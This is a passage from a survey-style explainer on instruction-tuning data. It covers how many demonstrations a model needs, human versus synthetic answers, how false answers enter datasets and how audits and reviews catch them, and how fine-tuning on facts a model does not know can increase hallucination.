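A small program doesn't imply a small dataset, though. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count the length of the finished program but not the work of finding it, which could involve trying many prompts. A small program can also hold many examples. Their maths training set, an expanded version of GSM8K, has 395,000 examples and takes up about 30 million bits, or roughly 76 bits per example. At that rate, 151 kilobytes would hold about 16,000 examples. The exact number would depend on the model and on which examples came first, but it is far above 1,000.

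The results in bits are therefore compatible with the rising scores that Raghavendra and colleagues found. Vergara-Browne and colleagues included a target score in their definition because a task may need a little information for a good result and a great deal for the best one. SmolLM3, the smallest model they tested, stopped improving on GSM8K only when the program reached about 6.2 gigabytes.

| Study | Alignment would be superficial if ... | Result |
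|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | it changed few tokens, mostly of style | It did for chat |
| Raghavendra and colleagues | a few examples were enough for scores to level off | Format levelled off, but scores kept rising |
| Vergara-Browne and colleagues | a short program could reach a high score | It often could, but not always the best score |

All three sets of results fit the view that a model gains most of its abilities in pretraining and picks up a format from very few examples. Raghavendra and colleagues count improvement beyond that point as evidence against the hypothesis, because the model becomes better at the task. Vergara-Browne and colleagues could accept the same improvement and still call the adaptation superficial, provided that the program is short enough. Their version of the hypothesis is more precise but still hard to refute, because they set no limit on how long a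 "short" program may be. The measure used by Raghavendra and colleagues is the most useful for a developer who pays by the example, since it predicts how much the next thousand examples will improve the model.

### Hard mathematics from 817 problems

*LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a result that seems to contradict those curves. A model trained on 817 mathematics problems with detailed solutions solved 57.1 per cent of problems from AIME, a difficult American school competition, and 94.8 per cent of those in MATH, a standard benchmark. Earlier models given SFT on about a hundred times as many examples had scored 6.5 and 59.2 per cent.

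Their explanation extends LIMA's to reasoning. They argue that if a model has already learned the relevant mathematics in pretraining, a few solutions that demonstrate careful, extended working can lead it to use that knowledge, provided it has room to write long chains of reasoning. They also point out that pretraining now includes much more mathematics. By their account, Llama 3 was trained on 3.7 trillion tokens for mathematical reasoning alone, about twice as many as Llama 2 was trained on across all subjects.

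Ye and colleagues selected the 817 problems from tens of millions of candidates. They first discarded any that a 7-billion-weight mathematics model could solve in a few attempts. They then ran stronger reasoning models, including DeepSeek's R1, on the rest and kept only the problems that these models often failed. Finally, they balanced the subjects and removed problems that repeated the same ideas. They started with official solutions where these existed and supplemented them with others.

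LIMO is strong evidence that a large training set isn't always necessary for difficult reasoning. Which of its features explain the result is less clear, because the comparison with earlier models changed the problems, the kind of solution and the number of examples together. LIMO also doesn't show that performance had reached a plateau at 817 examples. Performance could still rise as more of LIMO's own examples are used, like the curves in the table above, but from a much higher starting point. The explanation based on pretrained knowledge is also difficult to test unless someone measures that knowledge separately. Otherwise, any success or failure can be explained by assuming that the model had or lacked the knowledge.

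Vergara-Browne and colleagues cite LIMO alongside LIMA and s1, also from 2025, as evidence that a pretrained model needs little data to adapt. LIMO is weaker evidence than LIMA about human writing because it relied on models to decide which problems to include. Selecting its small dataset therefore took a great deal of machine work.

### Writing answers or ranking them

Labellers can spend time ranking answers as well as writing them. Ouyang and colleagues found that the rankings helped a lot. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model, which was trained with both SFT and RLHF, over the SFT model of the same size in 73.4 per cent of comparisons.

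One reason may be that ranking gets more judgements from each prompt. A labeller who ranks four answers provides 6 pairwise comparisons, and one who ranks nine provides 36. OpenAI had labellers rank answers to about 33,000 prompts, which produced at least 199,000 comparisons. The RLHF stage used another 31,000 customer prompts, but labellers didn't write or rank answers to these because the reward model scored the answers.

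Training on rankings can also make a model's answers better than the labellers' own, because people can often recognise a better explanation than they could write. A model that perfectly imitated the labellers' answers would only match them. Ouyang and colleagues set the reward scale so that the labellers' demonstrations scored zero on average, and RLHF could push the model's answers above that. However, people may also prefer an answer that merely sounds better.

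A developer can't use the 73.4 per cent to decide how to divide a fixed budget between demonstrations and rankings, because InstructGPT was trained on the rankings in addition to all the SFT model's demonstrations. The developer would need to compare InstructGPT with an SFT model for which people had spent the same number of additional hours writing more answers. The SFT model had also already benefited from the rankings, since Ouyang and colleagues used reward-model scores to choose between versions of it.

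### Human and synthetic answers

A developer who wants more demonstrations can also have a model write them. Lambert reports that large synthetic sets had become the best choice for most tasks by 2026. Whether a particular project needs human writing depends on what it would add.

*Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of training data on small models that could already follow instructions. The table shows average scores on four tests of mathematics, science and general academic knowledge.

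| Training data | Qwen 3 4B | Qwen 3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.10 | 59.54 |
| Human data | 71.92 | 60.70 |
| Self-Instruct, in which a model writes new instructions | 71.45 | 60.04 |
| ToEdit, which replaces some tokens in existing text | 71.98 | 60.70 |
| KITE, the researchers' own method | 72.86 | 61.52 |

Human data did better than Self-Instruct, and KITE did better than both. But KITE starts with a verified set, such as human data, and adds synthetic examples in several rounds, while a stronger outside model checks and standardises the answers. Its advantage of less than one point therefore supports adding checked synthetic data to human data, rather than replacing people.

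The small differences also call for caution because many of the reported scores are identical. For Qwen 3 1.7B, the scores for ToEdit and human data match to two decimal places on all four tests, and for the larger Qwen model they match on three of the four. Separately trained models would be very unlikely to match this often.

Training a model on questions it generates itself can widen the gap between its strong and weak subjects. Luo and colleagues estimated how well Llama 3 8B had mastered individual skills before and after training on accumulated synthetic data. It improved at some things it already did well, such as problems about money, and became worse at some weak subjects, including algebra and scheduling. Without guidance, a model tends to produce the kinds of questions to which it assigns the highest probability, so it gets little practice in its weak subjects.

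KITE tries to correct this. It uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate which skills are weak, then prompts the model for new questions on those skills. The model answers each question several times, and Luo and colleagues keep the questions on which plausible answers disagree moderately. Complete agreement suggests that there is little to learn, and very wide disagreement suggests that the question is too hard for the model. The stronger model then supplies a verified answer. This method works best where answers can be checked. The tests don't include tasks such as writing a letter of condolence, for which neither disagreement between answers nor a verifier would identify the best answer so easily.

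The line between human and synthetic answers is also becoming harder to draw. Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026), in *FineInstructions*, describe a collection of more than a billion prompts and answers in which a model did the assembling but people had written most of the words. The researchers built it in four steps:

1. They collected millions of requests from chatbot logs, search engines, forums and earlier datasets, and had a model turn them into about 18 million templates with gaps for the particulars.
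2. A second model matched each web document with templates that it could both fill in and answer.
3. A third model completed the request and marked the passages that answered it. It could reword them slightly, but at least 80 per cent of each answer had to be an excerpt from the document.
4. A judging model scored each pair from 1 to 5, and the researchers kept those that scored at least 4.

This is close to what Zhou and colleagues did with forum answers and wikiHow articles, on a scale a million times larger. Patel and colleagues trained models from scratch on the pairs alone, and these models did better on three benchmarks of response quality than models trained on the same number of tokens from the original documents. An excerpt can still repeat an error in its source, and the judging model mainly checked whether the answer was relevant and concise.

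The methods also differ greatly in cost. Excerpts require only computing time, whereas an expert's answer can cost about $200, as in the Mercor project. Human writing is most worth paying for when neither the web nor a model can supply an answer that someone can verify cheaply. Examples include specialist questions at the edge of what models can do, small sets that establish a particular manner of answering, and languages with little text online. Much of the remaining human work is grading, as it is for many of Mercor's contractors.

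### Choosing a size

No general number follows from these experiments. For format, 100 examples may be plenty. For grade-school maths, Llama 3 8B was still improving at 7,500. A developer can find out where a project lies by collecting examples in stages and measuring what each stage adds:

1. **Set aside test prompts first,** with enough of each kind to score separately. Examples that share an instruction or a source document should all go on the same side of the split. Otherwise, the test may reward memory.
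2. **Train on nested subsets,** such as 125, 250, 500 and 1,000 examples, where each set contains the one before. A change in score then comes from the added examples and not from a different draw. Start from the same base model each time, but tune the training settings for each size, since a setting that suits 1,000 examples may not suit 125.
3. **Test new kinds of prompt separately.** From the 1,000-example set, train one model with 200 more examples of the same kinds and another with 200 of a new kind. If only the second improves, the set lacked variety and not volume.
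4. **Stop when another doubling isn't worth its cost,** judging by the quality of the model's answers on the test prompts and not by the training loss.

The third step is easy to skip, and Zhou and colleagues left it out when they tested the effect of quantity. Scoring each kind of prompt separately also guards against the problem Luo and colleagues found, where an average score hides a decline in one skill.

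The last step must allow for chance. For a score near 50 per cent on 300 prompts, the 95 per cent margin of error is nearly 6 points either way. On the fitted curve for Dolly, going from 1,000 to 2,000 examples adds only 1.4 points. Such a test would probably miss that gain, and a developer could wrongly conclude that more examples no longer help. Comparing the two models prompt by prompt reduces this risk, as does repeating the training with different random seeds.

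Cost matters because a power law never levels off completely. On the curve for grade-school maths, the same doubling adds about 4.5 points. At $200 an answer, the extra 1,000 examples would cost $200,000, or about $44,000 a point, which might be worthwhile for a medical assistant but not for a hobby project. It is also unsafe to extend the curve very far. At about 280,000 examples, the equation for Llama 3 8B gives a score above 100 per cent, so the real curve must bend before that, and only further measurements would show where.

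## Checking whether the answers are true

A larger dataset usually contains more false answers as well as more true ones. If 4 per cent of Dolly's 15,000 or so answers were false, about 600 demonstrations would train a model to make false statements, and they would count toward the training loss in the same way as the true ones.

### How false answers get in

*How to detect bad data in your instruction tuning dataset* (He, Garg and Mueller) lists several false answers from Dolly. One Databricks employee wrote that the capital of Brazil is Rio de Janeiro, which stopped being true in 1960. Another put border collies in a list of birds. The post, which promotes software from the company Cleanlab, gives no error rate, so it shows that such answers exist but not how common they are.

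Writers also make mistakes with a source in front of them. One Dolly prompt supplied a list of people named Liebers with their years of birth and asked who was the eldest. The writer chose Mario (1960) over Matthias (1958). Another prompt asked which magazine Alex Prager was director of photography for. According to the supplied passage, Kathy Ryan held that job, but the writer accepted the false premise and named Ryan's magazine. Even careful copying reproduces any mistakes in the source.

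Time pressure makes all of this more likely. Contractors who checked answers from Google's chatbot Bard told Bloomberg, in a report republished by Fortune (2023), that they worked with minimal training under frenzied deadlines. According to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*, they sometimes had as little as three minutes per answer, and Google's guidelines included the sentence "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check." These contractors graded answers instead of writing them, but a writer with three minutes would have no more time to look things up.

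Answers from public forums come with votes, which LIMA used as a filter, but a vote records approval rather than accuracy. On a programming question, some voters may have run the code, but on a question about Roman cooking most can only judge whether the answer sounds right. Voters can also see the current score before they vote, so a popular mistake can attract more votes.

Some researchers have treated human answers as a standard of truth. *Factcheck-Bench* (2023) used Dolly's human-written answers as the "gold reference" when looking for ChatGPT responses that might be false, and kept the responses that differed most from them. A mistake in Dolly could therefore have led to a correct response being selected as possibly false.

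### The errors in Donkii

Weber-Genzel, Litschko and colleagues (2023) made a more systematic study in *DONKII*. They marked some examples in three existing training datasets as erroneous and others as correct.

| Collection | Source of the answers | Average answer | Marked erroneous | Marked correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3 | Existing language datasets, with prompt templates written by people | 9 words | 12,237 | 12,237 |
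| Super-Natural Instructions | Existing language datasets, with instructions written by people | 6 words | 585 | 1,088 |
| Alpaca | An OpenAI model | 44 words | 146 | 173 |

Unlike these datasets, Dolly and InstructGPT's set contain full answers that people wrote specifically for them. In the first two, people wrote the instructions and converted older data, so most answers are labels or short phrases. A language model generated Alpaca's answers.

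The researchers used a different method to establish the errors in each collection. P3 was too large to check, so they inspected the 20 tasks that looked most suspicious, corrected what they found, and deliberately added similar errors to 20 tasks. In some tasks they blanked every answer. In others they cut half of the prompts short, or replaced about half of the answers with a model's output or with the answer to a different example.

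Super-Natural Instructions compared the first version of 1,613 tasks with the version after peer review. Answers had changed in 455 tasks. In 17 of these, three annotators agreed that at least 90 per cent of the changed examples had contained an error. For example, one passage explained how twins can have different fathers, but the recorded answer to whether they can was "No".

Researchers took 300 Alpaca examples that were missing from a version that volunteers had cleaned, and paired each with the most similar example in the cleaned version. Three of the researchers compared the pairs without knowing which version each example came from. They marked an error only if all three agreed after discussion.

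The counts are not error rates. P3's errors are artificial, and the Alpaca sample came from examples that volunteers had already changed or removed. The 17 tasks are about 1 per cent of those compared, but this figure includes only widespread errors that reviewers had already found.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues sorted the errors into six categories:

- **Incorrect output:** a blank, ungrammatical or wrong answer, or one that doesn't follow the instruction
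- **Factual knowledge and mathematics:** a false, outdated or miscalculated answer, such as giving the average of 10, 12 and 15 as 12.67 when it is 12.33
- **Noise:** stray text such as "NoInput"
- **Underspecified input:** a request to summarise an article that isn't there, followed by a summary
- **Model-modality mismatch:** a task that requires a text-only model to view an image or open a web page
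- **Formatting:** for example, words run together

Only 14 of the 146 Alpaca errors were factual or mathematical, while 77 were noise. Donkii is useful as a catalogue of possible errors, but it doesn't measure how often people write false answers.

### Finding errors from a model's probabilities

The researchers tested four ways of ranking examples from most to least suspicious. All four use the probabilities that a model assigns to the tokens of the recorded answer while it trains on the data. The most successful was the negative average probability:

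S = −(1/E) Σₑ (1/L) Σₗ pₑ,ₗ

E is the number of passes through the data, L is the number of tokens in the answer, and pₑ,ₗ is the probability of token l during pass e. An answer with a higher S is more suspicious. The other methods use the answer's perplexity, the probability of its least likely token, or how much more likely the top alternative is than each recorded token.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues scored the rankings by average precision, which is high when erroneous examples come near the top. A random ranking's score roughly equals the proportion of examples that are erroneous. They tried models of four sizes, and the table gives each method's best result.

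| Collection | Random order | Average probability | Perplexity | Minimum probability | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3 | 50.0 | 84.3 | 76.1 | 58.6 | 53.6 |
| Super-Natural Instructions | 34.9 | 48.1 | 33.4 | 34.5 | 34.1 |
| Alpaca | 45.1 | 55.4 | 54.5 | 51.3 | 51.4 |

Average probability worked well on the artificial errors but much less well on natural ones. On Super-Natural Instructions, the other three methods did no better than chance. These results slightly overstate how well the methods would work in practice, because a developer whose data had no errors marked wouldn't know which model size to choose.

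The methods are likely to miss popular misconceptions. They find answers to which the model assigns a low probability, but a common mistake, like "It is Istanbul" in the earlier example, can be more probable than a true answer. On the 14 factual and mathematical errors in Alpaca, ranking by average probability scored 55.7, compared with 29.8 for a random order, but 14 errors are too few to rely on.

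Errors in training data can carry over to the trained model, but they don't always. P3 had a template for asking whether two questions meant the same thing, and every recorded answer to it was blank. T0, a model trained on P3, always returned a blank when the researchers used that template. In another experiment, they trained one model on 6,985 examples, about 8 per cent of them erroneous, and a second on the same set with those examples corrected. On new tasks, the first model scored 35.7 per cent for overlap with reference answers and the second scored 35.9 per cent. The first model also answered some prompts correctly despite having trained on wrong answers to them. Neither experiment isolated the effect of false statements of fact.

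### Chatbot answers from human writers

A writer can also paste an answer from a chatbot. The first estimates of how often this happens came from summarising tasks, which are slow for people and easy for a model. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that 33 to 46 per cent of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk used a model for such a task. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) put the figure at around 30 per cent on Prolific, a platform for recruiting research participants. Asking people not to use a model and showing them the text as an image cut the estimate from 27.6 to 15.9 per cent. Of 31 workers with clear signs of model use, only 11 admitted it.

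The share of participants who appear to use a language model differs greatly between platforms. In mid-2025, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey on Mechanical Turk and Prolific. They flagged participants who copied its questions and pasted in outside text, or who admitted using a model. These made up 83.7 per cent of participants on Mechanical Turk and 8 per cent on Prolific, though the Prolific figure is only 4 people out of 50, and the researchers could not confirm who had used a model. When they disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, 29.4 per cent of the responses were of low quality, such as "yes" in reply to an open question.

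The latest estimate, from October 2026, is much lower. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with 712,930 of their submissions. ChatGPT had contributed to 1 per cent of the submissions, although 68 per cent of the workers had used it at least once. The figure for these workers may be higher because most of them also used other AI services, and the researchers didn't have those records.

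This is the best evidence on Prolific as a whole, but it probably understates the risk for demonstrations. Workers were more likely to use ChatGPT on longer and better-paid tasks, and writing a full answer takes longer and pays more than most surveys. Five per cent of workers were responsible for 64 per cent of the assisted submissions, so a dataset by 40 writers could easily include one or two such people, each contributing hundreds of answers. Workers also risked little by using ChatGPT, because researchers approved 99.6 per cent of assisted submissions. They paid the workers in all 60 cases where the instructions had clearly forbidden AI.

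Evidence about contractors who produce training data is thinner. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarises internal documents that Inc. magazine obtained from Scale AI, one of OpenAI's suppliers for InstructGPT. The documents describe a project for Google in 2023 and 2024 that was meant to employ experts but was flooded by contributors with gibberish, incorrect information and "GPT-generated thought processes". A former manager said that nobody verified the contributors' degrees. Scale AI disputes the account and says it removed spam before anything reached customers.

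Detection is unlikely to solve the problem of crowd workers submitting model-written answers. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) conclude from earlier research that reliable detection in crowdsourced text is "not yet feasible". They also surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected free-text answers from crowd workers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed model-written answers, and six of them had kept such answers in their data without any special treatment. Claims that answers collected since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 are human-written therefore need evidence, such as a record of the writer's keystrokes.

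An answer pasted from a language model can be true. In the Prolific summarising study, the summaries that a classifier attributed to models kept more of the essential keywords than the others did. But the writer may not have checked the pasted answer, and several writers may paste the same mistake.

### Review by three people

Suppose three reviewers independently check a false answer, and each misses the error with probability q. If the answer passes when at least two reviewers accept it, the probability that it gets through is

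q³ + 3q²(1 − q) = 3q² − 2q³

| Each reviewer misses | Majority lets it through | All three let it through |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 21.6% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 12.5% |
| 70% | 78.4% | 34.3% |

A majority vote helps only when each reviewer is more likely than not to notice the error. On a subject where each reviewer misses 70 per cent of errors, a majority vote of three catches fewer errors than one reviewer alone. Open Assistant's acceptance rule worked roughly like a majority vote, so its protection against false answers depended on whether the volunteers knew the subject.

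Requiring all three reviewers to accept an answer is much stricter than requiring a majority, but it also rejects more true answers. If each reviewer independently rejects 10 per cent of true answers, the majority rule rejects 2.8 per cent of them and the stricter rule rejects 27.1 per cent.

These figures assume that reviewers make mistakes independently, which they don't if they share misconceptions or all ask the same chatbot. If every reviewer misses the same fifth of the errors and independently misses 12.5 per cent of the rest, each still misses 30 per cent overall, but a majority of three lets through 23.4 per cent instead of 21.6. The difference is much larger with more reviewers. A majority of 11 would let through only 7.8 per cent of errors if their mistakes were independent, but about 20 per cent if they all missed the same fifth, and hiring more people would not bring that below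 20.

### Auditing a sample

A developer can estimate how many false answers remain by checking a random sample. If the auditor finds k errors in n answers, the observed rate is p = k/n, and the Wilson formula gives a 95 per cent interval for the true rate, with z = 1.96:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Four errors in a sample of 100 answers give an interval of 1.6 to 9.8 per cent for the error rate. In a dataset of Dolly's size, that is between about 240 and 1,470 false answers. A sample of 300 with no false answers is still consistent with an error rate of about 1 per cent, because at that rate about 5 per cent of such samples would contain none.

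The sample also has to account for errors shared by related examples. Weber-Genzel and colleagues found that errors often affected much of a task at once, and a random sample could miss a small task entirely. When many demonstrations share an instruction, as in the InstructGPT set, an auditor should check at least one demonstration for each instruction, or sample the instructions themselves.

The intervals allow for chance but not for the auditor's own mistakes. If the auditor notices a share s of false answers and wrongly flags a share f of true ones, and the true error rate is r, the expected share of flagged answers is

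sr + f(1 − r)

An audit that flags 4 per cent of answers as false could understate or overstate the actual rate. If the auditor catches 70 per cent of false answers and never flags a true one, the actual rate would be 5.7 per cent. If the auditor also flags 2 per cent of true answers, it would be only 2.9 per cent. An auditor who shares all the writers' misconceptions could find no errors, however large the sample.

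Such mistakes are easy to find in published audits. Cleanlab's post cites four Dolly answers as examples of factual inaccuracy. The answers about Rio and the birds are plainly false. The third credits the Brazilian Santos-Dumont with inventing the aeroplane, a claim many Brazilians would defend. The fourth says the world celebrates Hindi Diwas on 10 January. Cleanlab corrects this to 14 September, India's national Hindi Day, but World Hindi Day is on 10 January, so the writer was probably right. Donkii's annotation guidelines contain a similar mistake. They class "The Box" as clearly wrong for the most popular song released in 2020 because it came out in 2019, but prefer "Blinding Lights", which also came out in 2019.

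*Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs* (2025) reports an audit of this kind, though of synthetic answers. A model acting as judge found clear errors in 11 of 40 answers (27.5 per cent, with an interval of 16 to 43 per cent). Including less certain errors raised the count to 16 answers. No person checked the judge's verdicts, so the paper calls the rate indicative. Comparable independent audits of Dolly and Open Assistant are hard to find.

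### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Where it works best | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Cited sources | Facts in reference works | A wrong or misread source |
| Expert review | Specialist subjects | Oversights and beliefs common in the field |
| Executable tests | Code and calculations | Cases that the tests leave out |
| Two independent answers | Questions with one short answer | A mistake or chatbot that both writers share |
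| Model-assisted checking | Large sets of common facts | Errors that the model also makes |

Sources make an answer easier to check and let others challenge a reviewer's verdict. For *SMOL* (2025), a translation dataset, three raters judged the accuracy of each of 584 model-written documents, explaining their verdicts and citing sources. Agreement between pairs of raters was high, at 0.82 to 0.87 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Raters who agree could still share a mistake, but users can check the cited sources themselves. The dataset marks a document as containing errors if even one rater found a problem, the stricter of the two review rules above.

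Expert review works well when the subject is familiar and the answers are short. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports that tutors in a British classroom trial checked 3,617 messages drafted by a tutoring model and flagged five as inaccurate. One misstated a pupil's answer about common factors, and another contained a Chinese word. The count is a minimum because it includes only the errors the tutors noticed. Donkii's annotators, also experts, sometimes missed crucial details until they discussed an example together, but after these discussions their final verdicts were no longer independent.

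When a program can check an answer, using one is usually the most reliable way to catch errors. One Alpaca answer correctly adds 3, 4, 6, 10 and 11 to get 34, but then gives 34/5 as 6.4. A single line of code would return 6.8. Tests of longer programs can miss errors that their cases don't cover. For example, a sorting function that drops repeated numbers will pass every test in which the numbers are all different. Most requests can't be checked by running code at all. Writing and brainstorming made up more than half of what OpenAI's customers asked for.

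Collecting two answers to the same question can expose a mistake without an expert. If each writer is wrong 10 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong only 1 per cent of the time. If both paste the same answer from a chatbot with the same error rate, both will be wrong 10 per cent of the time, and their agreement will make the wrong answer look confirmed. This risk is realistic because Xu and Malkin found that suspected chatbot answers were noticeably more alike than the others.

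Models can check far more answers than people can, but their scores are erratic. In the post by He and colleagues, Cleanlab's software gave the answer naming Rio as Brazil's capital a trustworthiness score of 0.008 out of 1. In a second Cleanlab tutorial, *Discover Bad Data/Responses in any LLM/Human-Written Dataset*, the same answer scored 0.417, while a harmless opinion about why dogs are better for people's health than cats scored 0.383, so any cutoff that caught the error would also have caught the opinion. Current models should catch this error but may still miss subtler ones. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) used published corrections to identify the kinds of mistakes people make, tested models on similar ones, and found that some kinds were hard to detect.

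*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), a study of models as annotators in research, warns that researchers can't predict when or how a model will fail, and finds that combining models with human experts works better than using models alone. For demonstrations, a sensible combination is to have people check the answers a model flags and a random sample of those it passes. The developer needs that sample to estimate how many errors the model missed.

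### Questions that no reviewer can settle

Some answers remain unverified even after these checks. Nobody may yet know the right answer, as with a forecast or the best plan for an untried experiment. Or a qualified reviewer may exist, but the project has no access to one. In the Aya project, one person did all the writing and editing in Zulu, so no second contributor could check a Zulu answer about local history.

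The writer can often make an answer easier to check by claiming less. "Santos-Dumont invented the aeroplane" is open to dispute, but any reviewer with a reference book can confirm that the Wright brothers flew in 1903, that Santos-Dumont flew in France in 1906, and that many Brazilians credit him with the invention. If an answer makes a recommendation about an untried experiment, a specialist can check the facts and calculations behind it, but nobody can yet confirm that the recommendation is the best one. The answer should therefore present the recommendation as a judgement and give the reasons.

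If the answer can't be narrowed in this way, the developer has to leave it out or label it as unverified. Leaving it out avoids training on a possible falsehood but removes an example of how to handle a hard question. If the answer is kept with a label, later users can at least decide whether to use it, and correct it if someone settles the question.

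## How training on the answers can produce new errors

A model can repeat a false answer from its dataset, but training can also produce errors that no writer made. When a true answer contains facts that the base model never learned, training on it can encourage the model to guess, or can disrupt what it learned earlier. A model generating text on its own can stray from the kind of text in its demonstrations. Training on wrong answers about one subject can also change a model's behaviour on others.

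### True answers that the model does not know

In a 2023 talk, the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman argued that correct demonstrations can teach a model to hallucinate (present false statements as fact). According to The Decoder, he compared a base model's knowledge to a graph of linked facts, and fine-tuning to learning a function that operates on the graph. A demonstration that gives "Sci-Fi" as the genre of *Star Wars* teaches the model to report what it knows, provided the graph contains that fact. But if the graph doesn't contain the name of the film about Han Solo, a demonstration with the answer "Solo" teaches the model to answer without knowing.

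Careful writing can't prevent these errors, because the writer doesn't know what the model knows. Gao (2021) had already pointed out in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* that the human demonstrator may know more than the model.

Goldberg (2023) gives a more detailed version of the argument in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. It applies to questions that a model must answer from memory, not to summarising a supplied text or inventing a story. When a demonstration contains a fact the model doesn't know, the model may memorise that one answer, which does little harm. But developers want models to generalise from demonstrations, and a model that generalises from this one learns to make up answers.

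Readers of Goldberg's post raised two objections. The first was that InstructGPT's SFT models hallucinated less than GPT-3, but OpenAI measured this on tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, to which Schulman's argument doesn't apply. The second, which only an experiment could settle, was that training usually updates all of a model's weights, so it could add the missing fact to the model's knowledge, as pretraining does.

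### Training on known and unknown facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, first tested which facts a base model, Google's PaLM 2-S, knew. They used short questions and answers derived from the database Wikidata, and put each question to the model with ten different sets of worked examples. For each set, they recorded one answer generated by always choosing the most probable token and 16 answers drawn at random, for a total of 170 answers per question.

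| Category | Most probable answer | Random answers | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Always right | – | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| Maybe known | Sometimes right | – | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| Weakly known | Never right | Sometimes right | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) |
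| Unknown | Never right | Never right | 36% | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts and trained the model on each for 50 epochs. They tested it on facts that weren't in the training sets, so it had to answer from what it had learned before.

The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Accuracy on held-out questions was usually highest after 5 to 10 epochs, when the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. If Gekhman and colleagues stopped there, removing the unknown examples made almost no difference. With longer training, the model memorised them too, and its test accuracy fell. A linear equation described the relationship well (R² = 0.86):

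accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the number of known examples the model has learned, as a share of the training set, and U is the same share for unknown examples. If the model memorises unknown facts amounting to a tenth of the training set, it loses about 0.8 percentage points of accuracy. Accuracy also fell on seven kinds of question that were absent from training, though the penalty for U was smaller there (3.0 instead of 8.3).

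Training on one category at a time gave more extreme results:

| Training examples | All test questions, early stop | All test questions, 50 epochs | Highly known questions, early stop | Highly known questions, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

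After 50 epochs of training only on unknown facts, the model gave wrong answers to 44 per cent of the questions it had reliably answered correctly before. The best training examples were facts it could recall only unreliably, perhaps because they trained it to recall such facts.

This is convincing evidence that training on true answers can make a model less accurate, but the conditions were unusual. The experiment used one model, answers of a few words, and 50 epochs of training. InstructGPT's developers trained on their demonstrations for only 16 epochs, and LIMA's for at most 15.

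### Guessing and forgetting

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found the same pattern in three newer models, two from the Qwen 2.5 family and one from Llama 3.1. They trained each model on 8,000 facts it reliably got right and 8,000 it never got right. In the smallest model, accuracy on other facts of the first kind peaked at 93 per cent within the first two epochs, then fell by about 15 points. When they left out the facts the model never got right, accuracy stayed level.

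The model learned about 95 per cent of the new facts, which partly supports the objection that training can add facts. But it also gave wrong answers to questions it had previously answered correctly. Kaplan and colleagues argue that the main cause is interference between similar facts, not a learned habit of guessing.

To test this, the researchers invented places and assigned each one to a real country. Some names resembled real ones, such as "Bergadena", made from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". They made two intermediate kinds by replacing one or two tokens in the realistic names, and trained the model on 10,000 places of each kind. If unknown facts do harm by teaching a model to guess, the realistic and random names should do about equal harm.

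| Invented names | Similarity to real cities inside the base model | Loss of accuracy on real places |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

With a million places, the realistic names lowered the score by 39 points and the identifiers lowered it by no more than 4. The model represents Bergadena and Milan in similar ways, so an update that links Bergadena to Greece also makes the model more likely to place Milan in Greece.

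The experiment explains the forgetting well, but it is weaker evidence against Schulman. His prediction concerns questions a model can't answer, whereas the model had previously answered all the test questions here correctly. Training on random identifiers might also teach a model to guess only about random identifiers. Schulman's account also has some direct support. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites 2024 work in which models facing unfamiliar questions imitated the answers their training data gave to unfamiliar questions. Guessing and forgetting could easily both occur, since guessing involves facts a model lacks and forgetting involves facts it already has.

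### Matching the answers to the model's knowledge

Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answer to every unknown question with "I don't know". They used a training set in which half of the facts were unknown. The accuracy they report covers only the questions that the model answered, but multiplying it by the share answered gives results for all the questions:

| Training answers to unknown questions | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
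|---|---|---|---|
| The true answer, early stop | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| The true answer, 50 epochs | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know", early stop | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| "I don't know", 50 epochs | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

The new answers cut the share of false answers by more than half but also lowered the share of right answers by 4 to 7 percentage points, a good trade-off for most purposes.

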